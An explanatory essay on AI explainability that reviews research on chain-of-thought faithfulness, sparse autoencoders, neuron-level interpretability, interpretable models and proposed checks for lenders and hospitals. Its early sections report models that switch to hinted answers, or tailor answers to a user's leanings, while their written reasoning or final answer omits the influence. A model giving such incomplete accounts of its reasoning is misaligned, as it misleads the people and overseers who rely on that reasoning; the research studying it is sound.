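Researchers can't directly observe which part of a prompt produced an answer, but they can add something to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern (described in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

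The test now usually works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple share:

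$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Some switches to the hinted answer may have nothing to do with the hint. With four options, a model that changes its answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions and uses only questions the model answered correctly without the hint.

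In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen used six kinds of hint to test whether reasoning models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Young also used a separate keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answer. The table shows results for six of the 12 models.

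| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
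| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most to customers, who will usually see the answer but not the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, but its answers never did. Young calls this suppression. That term may be too strong, because the prompts asked only for one option, not a full account of how the model chose it. But a bank that copied such answers into its letters would still leave out something that had changed the decision.

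The first two columns show how much the result depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B gets a nearly perfect score for honesty if any mention of the hint counts, but a much lower one if the reasoning has to show that the answer depended on the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, isn't an objective property of a model. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor's hint, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

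The wording of the hints matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic team's test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. Young adds that the model may have changed between the two tests and that the judge in the later one was more lenient. So the newer figures are not evidence that models have become more honest.

Models also acknowledged some hints far more often than others. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when the prompt included a purported stolen answer key, and 35.5% of the time when it included a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

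Nearly all these hints point to wrong answers, which may make the results look better than they should. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. When the Anthropic team trained models with rewards for using a hint, the models used it more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A shortcut resembles these helpful and rewarded hints because it gives right answers throughout training. The hint test may therefore overstate how often a model would mention a shortcut it had learned.

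### A patient who refuses insulin

People in high-stakes fields already treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used chain of thought (38%) presented it as a way to make the model interpretable. Across all fields, about a quarter of such papers did so.

A language model's written reasoning can contradict its answer. In one exam question, an 87-year-old woman in hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, refuses insulin. She is nearly blind, may lose her legs, and understands that she will die without treatment. The prompt gave DeepSeek-R1 four options, but also contained what looked like leaked grading code, which listed seeking a court order for a guardian as the answer. According to the model's written reasoning, the patient was competent and the straightforward choice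 was to offer insulin but let her refuse it, yet its final answer was to seek the court order.

Two capable language models disagreed about whether the reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it did, and the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not. A single question can't provide an error rate for medicine. But a doctor given this recommendation would have to work out, from several hundred words of mostly sound medical ethics, that the conclusion came from the code rather than the ethical arguments.

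### Influences from documents

A sentence about a Stanford professor is easy to notice, but in ordinary use a model may be influenced by a document it opens while working. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* with 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Each prompt contained information about someone's leanings, for example that they were liberal or conservative. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, meaning software that fetches documents for the model. For answers that followed the person's leanings, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which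 is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the leanings at all.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw material, and less often when the information came through a tool than in a message. The message-tool gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor reading doesn't seem to explain the results, since 11 of the models each identified the right leaning from the documents more than 80% of the time in a separate task. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the message-tool gap for seven of them and widened it for four.

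A bank's assistant would often work under the less favourable conditions. It would fetch the loan file through a tool, and the file might include emails in which the loan officer complains about self-employed borrowers. If the assistant tailors a share $f$ of its recommendations to such emails, and its reasoning records this in a share $v$ of those cases, then the share that it tailors without any record is

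$$f(1-v).$$

Across the 15 models, $f$ was 0.43 for raw material that came through a tool. If $v$ were one half, about 21% of recommendations would follow the officer's prejudice without a record of it. This value of $v$ is hypothetical. The true value varies greatly between models and also depends on the judge, since a second judge gave higher rates for every model.

### Incomplete reasons

Nobody can list everything that influenced a decision. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They ran the test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same cases.

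One test replaces the model's whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and the share reached 60%. Another test retrains the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one model, forgetting a step changed the answer in at least half the chains the test could assess.

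The written reasoning often influences the model's answer even when it omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry part of its effect, presumably because the hint has slanted what the model wrote. A chain of thought is therefore not always an afterthought. This doesn't help readers much, because they see the slanted argument without learning what slanted it.

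They also generated many chains of thought for each question and asked how often at least one would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor's hint, the figure for one model was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the model leaves the hint out only because it is being brief. But repetition makes almost any rate look good. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

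$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A refused applicant gets one letter, not 16. With hints hidden in formatting or in data about the question, more attempts barely helped.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's stated reasons aren't necessarily false just because they omit a hint. But for many legal purposes, an explanation must also be complete. American lenders, for example, may not leave out a main reason for refusing credit, and a hint that reverses the decision would surely be a main reason.

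### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model has little need to write about a hint it can use immediately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is much more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer.

METR chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then added a clue to each answer. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were simple, such as a professor's opinion of the answer. Others took some working out, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured the difficulty of each clue by how confidently the model could solve it without writing any reasoning.

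METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that were too hard to use without written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

This result is impressive, but it depends on a generous definition, which counted reasoning as faithful if it either showed the main steps or acknowledged the clue. METR gives the example of a model that claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then adds 7, as the clue says. This reasoning passes because it shows the steps, even though the model gives a false account of where they came from. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful, even with difficult clues.

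The result is therefore most reassuring about long calculations. If a model calculates whether an applicant can afford the repayments on several debts at different interest rates, its written arithmetic probably did produce the figure. But a foreign name or a postcode can easily affect its decision without any written reasoning, and such influences are among those that worry regulators most. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models can continue writing long after their answer is fixed, so even a long argument may have come after the decision.

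If a letter gives low income as the reason for a decision, someone with access to the model can test that counterfactually by changing the income and seeing whether the decision changes. This can show that income mattered, but it can't rule out other factors.

### Features inside the network

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation instead of the text it writes. Single neurons long seemed useless for this. For example, one well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, with each neuron contributing to several concepts.

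A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. At a chosen layer, the language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers $x$. The autoencoder turns this into a much longer list $z$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_1x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2z + b_2$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

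The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second pushes most entries of $z$, called features, to zero, so only a few are active for any given text. To find out what a feature means, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and have a language model write a description, such as "mentions of debt". A second model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

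In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores with much the same check that Guided Backpropagation failed. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models.

Interpretable features can appear even in a random network, because text has structure of its own and the network preserves some of it. If every occurrence of "debt" enters the network as the same list of numbers, a feature for "debt" can turn up in any network. Its description would be accurate, but it would not show what the model had learned to do with debt. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks, and measuring how abstract the features are.

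Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several kinds of method besides autoencoders, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The paper's title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions.

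### Reading single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that in 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs.

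Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis from preliminary audits, and the figure depends on what counts as one function. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts the weak responses will find more functions in the neuron than someone who ignores them.

A companion study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such descriptions more directly. AI agents described what each neuron in a different Qwen model does. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the passages the neuron did not respond to were random text. That is a fairly easy test of a description such as "the *Titanic*", because random text seldom mentions ships. Passages about the *Lusitania* would better test whether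 that description is right.

Their other test is harder to pass. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back values predicted from the description alone. Those values repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired. A description that merely sounded right would not have repaired so much. The result covers only strong responses, where descriptions work best.

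Tigges and colleagues also report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each piece of text. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, but it means that a complete account of one decision could be very long, even if every line were readable.

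In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated things on different occasions.

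People who rely on an automated description of when a neuron is active may not learn how the neuron affects the model's output. In one example, a neuron in a Llama model pushes the output towards the name "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Interventions can also mislead when they have no effect. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. If switching off one neuron has no effect, the description of that neuron may be false, or other neurons may serve the same function.

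In *Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training, so the neurons clearly have effects of their own. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. As with the planted shortcuts in X-rays, this is good evidence because the researchers knew what was there to find.

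Suppose an auditor studying a loan refusal finds a neuron that responds to women's names, switches it off, and sees the refusal become an approval. This shows that the neuron affected the decision, which a chain of thought alone could not establish. But, as with the hiring model and the biased test, it doesn't show whether the model was discriminating or correcting for a bias elsewhere in the file.

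## What to do while validation is incomplete

Lenders and hospitals have to choose models now, using the imperfect tests that exist. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this responsibly, most of which would move the burden of proof from the person who receives an explanation to the company that supplies it.

### Using models that people can read

Rudin would replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models, and suggests two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban a black box from certain decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Either rule would require the seller to show that the extra complexity is worthwhile.

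Short models also leave less room for mistakes. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, the share of forms with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73.$$

Readable results can help engineers improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again produced larger gains.

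How much accuracy people give up by using a simple model depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, generally beat deep networks on tables. Additive models, which score each feature with its own curve and add up the scores, also remain competitive with deep networks on tables, especially small ones. They do worse when the outcome depends on combinations of features.

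Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several readable models on six public datasets. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) | California house prices (error, lower is better) | Demand for shared bikes (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.825 | 0.728 | 141.9 |
| Additive, one curve per feature | 0.829 | 0.550 | 99.8 |
| Additive, with pairs of features | 0.831 | 0.462 | 49.4 |
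| Koike's model, 15 simple components | 0.824 | 0.589 | 66.0 |

On the diabetes data, a linear formula does almost as well as anything else in the table. On the bike data, adding interactions between pairs of features halves the additive model's error, probably because the features interact strongly. For instance, rush hour matters much less at weekends than on working days.

The more accurate models are harder to read, though. The bike data have 13 features, and the additive model with pairs can use up to 65 surfaces as well as 13 curves. Koike argues that such surfaces are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know about the subject. Koike's own model uses only smooth hills and valleys, each covering at most two features. A version with three components predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For one passenger, its sum is

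$$-0.010 + 0.005 - 2.012 + 0.097 = -1.92,$$

which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of that comes from one component, and a reader can look at that component's map to see why.

A seller could satisfy Rudin's milder rule by testing one weak simple model and reporting that it did badly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 tables and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, so a seller would have to try several methods to find a good one. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

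Simple models are a much less viable alternative for images and text. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they accept that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version.

Haufe and colleagues object that people misread simple models in the same way as explanations. One of their examples is a disease that is linked to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Suppose healthy blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age. A good model would then be

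$$\text{score} = \text{pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 100.$$

At a pressure of 140, a 60-year-old scores 10 and a 20-year-old scores 30. Age is only a suppressor variable here, like the payment in the bank account example, but many readers would conclude from these scores that older people are less likely to have the disease.

This objection applies to deep networks too. Someone who reads the formula knows exactly what the model computes and only has to find out how age and pressure are related in the data. With SHAP values for a deep network, the reader also has to ask whether the values describe the model correctly. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that a model with few features leaves less to investigate. A lender with a table of meaningful features should therefore try several simple models first, and use a black box only if it is clearly more accurate.

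### Explanations with a written guarantee

Some companies will keep their complex models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies should state in plain words what each explanation does and doesn't allow people to conclude.

In one example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old woman a loan and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She is assuming that her higher income and age won't count against her, and that having slightly more than $14,000 won't either, but the bank's counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee any of this.

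Their sample card is for a different applicant, whose data come from an old German credit dataset with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The table covers the card's statements one by one.

| What the lender states | What the applicant can conclude | What the lender has to check |
|---|---|---|
| You have no savings, so we refused the loan. Savings of 100 DM would change the decision. | An application with those savings, and nothing else changed, would succeed. | The model's output for one altered application |
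| This holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as you don't open a checking account. Your housing and other loans make no difference. | Saving more can't hurt, and neither can moving house. Opening a checking account might. | That every application within these limits leads to approval |
| A change in your job, your number of dependants or other features may alter the decision. | Nothing either way. After changing jobs, the applicant should ask again. | Which features the guarantee leaves out |
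| Similar applicants under 26.5, with no checking account and less than 100 DM, get the same refusal and the same advice. | The reason applies to a whole group. | That the model refuses everyone in this group, and would approve them after the same change |

The second statement is the most valuable. Let $x_C$ be the altered application and $t$ the score needed for approval. The guarantee is that there are limits $l$ and $u$ on either side of $x_C$ such that

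$$f(x) \geq t \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } l < x < u.$$

Günther and colleagues proved that this makes a counterfactual informative, in the technical sense described earlier, even if the model could be any continuous function. The guarantee about similar applicants also makes it informative. A promise that more savings never hurt an application is not enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the altered application in everything except savings.

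The card also commits the lender to a statement of how far the counterfactual extends. Without it, the applicant has to guess and is to blame for a wrong guess. If an applicant with a card comes back with 150 DM, no checking account and otherwise the same circumstances, and the lender refuses again, the applicant can show that the card was wrong without knowing anything about machine learning.

The sample card still leaves gaps that matter to an applicant. The applicant may turn 27 while saving, and it is unclear whether that would affect the promise. The card also has no expiry date, so a lender could retrain its model next month and refuse the applicant without having written anything false.

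A more serious problem is that the sample card describes a decision tree. Software can read the limits off the tree's yes-or-no tests, but a lender with a small tree could publish the tree itself instead. To guarantee the limits for a deep network, the lender would have to prove that every application within them leads to approval. It could instead test a random sample. If 1,000 random applications within the limits were all approved, the lender could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such applications would be denied. That is good evidence, but an applicant within the limits could still be denied.

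Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. When SHAP values for age rise from one patient to the next, the model's estimate may still fall with age, though a doctor would naturally expect it to rise. This happened in one of their examples because changing the patient's age also changed the SHAP values of other features. To check for this, the card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age, and shows the largest and smallest effects as dotted lines. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to assume that the estimate rises with age just because the SHAP values do.

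They have not yet tested whether either card prevents misunderstandings. The loan card is short enough that many applicants would probably understand it. The SHAP card has a chart for every feature, and clinicians have struggled with simpler pictures.

### Justifying the decision instead

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that borrowers need the kind of reasons a judge gives, rather than an explanation of how the model works. People expect a judge to give written reasons that connect the facts to the law, not to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert said so, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet the same standard.

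A justification might state that the repayments would take half of the applicant's income, and that the bank's policy and consumer credit law forbid lending on those terms. Górski argues that the new Consumer Credit Directive already requires something like this, because the explanation must cover the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. Górski's earlier studies also support the idea, because lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP did not know how to interpret it.

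A justification like this is much easier to argue with than a list of SHAP values, but it could be true in every detail and still hide the reason for the refusal. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of their postcode. An employee who has to justify the refusal afterwards can nearly always find a respectable reason in the file. A language model could do the same in seconds, and Górski admits that its justifications might only seem convincing. Górski proposes adding fixed rules written by experts, which would keep out some false statements but not true ones that had nothing to do with the decision.

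The comparison with judges also leaves out appeals. A judge's reasons matter because an appeal court can overturn a judgment if they don't support it. A lender's reasons would need to be open to a similar challenge. An auditor could provide part of that without an explanation method, by treating each stated reason as a rule. If a refusal letter gives repayments above 40% of income as the reason, the auditor can look up every applicant above that level. If the lender approved 300 out of 1,000 such applicants, the stated reason can't fully explain the refusal.

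A justification can't replace an account of what the model did, because European and American law both require lenders to describe the factors or procedure they actually used. But adding a justification would be useful, because the applicant could then challenge the lender's policy as well as its arithmetic.

### Approving the model and the method together

Medical software needs approval before hospitals can use it, so regulators can set conditions in advance, an opportunity they don't have with most lenders. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), Elangovan and Ting argue that companies should have to name their explanation method when they apply, and validate any new method they switch to later.

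Their evidence comes from three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They made heat maps partway through training and again near the end, and measured how much the bright areas overlapped. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times, so that corrected mistakes would not affect the result. They repeated this with two methods related to Grad-CAM.

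| Network | Accuracy near the end of training | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with one explanation method and DenseNet201 with the other. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, so a company could advertise only the higher figure without saying anything false.

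Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that stable maps aren't necessarily correct. The networks kept learning between the two measurements, and their AUC rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99, so a faithful map may have needed to change. The two methods are also closely related.

Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 for uses where explanations are critical, because they say all three networks perform equally well. The networks have nearly equal AUCs, but DenseNet201 got 6.4% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for each of the others. A hospital that followed this recommendation would get steadier heat maps, but it would also get more than twice as many errors.

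The brain-scan tests described earlier support joint approval better than that recommendation does. In those tests, how well Grad-CAM found the right region depended heavily on what the network was predicting. An explanation method that works with one network and task may fail with another, so it makes sense to approve the network and the explanation method together.

### Four checks from researchers at the FDA

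Regulators would also need to decide what to test. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and propose four criteria, in this order:

1. Consistency: similar images get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what an expert would mark.
3. Fidelity, another word for faithfulness, which they test by scrambling the network or deleting features.
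4. Usefulness: doctors work better or faster with the explanation.

The company would report the results on a scorecard, along with the intended users, the task and any known cases where the method fails.

Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria on 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known place. Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps, although the detector's accuracy stayed the same. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what matters, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activity. They did not test usefulness, which requires a study with clinicians, and they leave others to decide what score is good enough for a given use.

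Running the checks in this order saves money, because a company would not pay for a study with doctors until its method had passed the cheaper tests. But putting plausibility before fidelity is risky, because a map that correctly revealed a shortcut would be rejected as implausible before its fidelity was tested. Lago and colleagues themselves recommend judging the two criteria independently. It would be safer to test fidelity first, and to treat an implausible map as a possible fault in the network until someone has investigated it.

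### Starting from the question

Scores on these checks mean little until someone has decided what the explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first ask users what they need to know and turn that into a formal requirement. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and finally assess secondary qualities such as robustness.

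Existing attribution methods are mostly designed to show developers which features a model uses. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method can also meet the needs of regulators looking for discrimination and doctors checking a diagnosis.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

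Stating the question formally can also show that nobody can answer it with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that reliable advice on how to change a decision generally requires complete knowledge of causes and effects, which a lender almost never has. A lender is better off learning this before buying software that claims to give such advice.

The full process could take years, and even then a formal requirement might not capture what the users meant. Haufe and colleagues accept that there is no formal way to check this, and that data with known answers can't cover every real situation. But a buyer can start straight away by writing down what the explanations are supposed to show.

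### A hospital considers an X-ray classifier

Suppose a company offers a hospital a deep network that checks chest X-rays for ten kinds of finding and produces a saliency map for each. The salesperson shows a few maps that look excellent. Before looking at more, the hospital should list what its radiologists would use the maps to conclude, and ask for evidence that the maps support each conclusion.

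| Claim | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The bright area shows where the finding is. | Compare the maps with radiologists' outlines on the hospital's own X-rays, separately for each finding. | Whether the network used that area |
| The map depends on what the network learned. | Scramble the network's weights and make the map again. | Whether the map is right, since random noise also passes |
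| The network relied on the bright area. | Replace that area, and random areas of the same size, in several different ways, and compare the effects. | What the network did with the area |
| Small changes in dose or position don't move the bright area. | Make maps for slightly altered copies. | Whether the map has anything to do with the network |
| The map would reveal reliance on side markers. | Train one network to rely on them and another to ignore them, then compare the maps. | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
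| The network is right more often when its map looks sensible. | Have radiologists rate the maps without knowing the diagnosis, then compare accuracy for good and bad ratings. | Whether this holds for other patients or scanners |
| Radiologists make better decisions with the maps. | Randomly assign radiologists to work with or without them, and report cases where the network is wrong separately. | Whether this holds after an update |

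The hospital itself can do the comparison with outlines and, if the software accepts altered images, test those too. Only the company can scramble the weights or train new networks. The randomised study is probably too big for one hospital, since even the earlier study with 457 clinicians couldn't establish whether heat maps helped. The company is making the claim and will profit from it, so it should pay for the study.

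Radiologists are likely to draw some other conclusions that no present test can support. One is that the network uses no shortcuts. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 carries a tag that the network has learned to rely on. If someone looks through 500 maps, the chance that even one of them comes from a tagged image is

$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 0.05.$$

The tests also don't establish that the map for a particular patient is faithful, because they give averages. If replacing the bright area changed the output for 95% of the test images, a radiologist still wouldn't know whether today's patient belonged with the other 5%. Repeating the test on the patient's own X-ray would help somewhat, but the result could depend on what the software put in place of the bright area.

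A heatmap cannot show that the network based its answer on medically relevant evidence, because a bright patch over the lung could reflect either pneumonia or a chest drain.

The hospital should base its decision to buy the classifier on evidence of its accuracy, ideally from a trial with patients like its own. It could then switch on the maps only for findings where they match the radiologists' outlines well, which might include large areas of fluid but not small lesions. The instructions to staff should explain that a map suggests where to look, and that a sensible-looking map is no reason to accept a diagnosis unless the company has tested whether such maps indicate correct diagnoses. The contract should name the version of the network and the method that makes the maps. If the company changes either, the hospital should switch the maps off until someone has repeated the tests.
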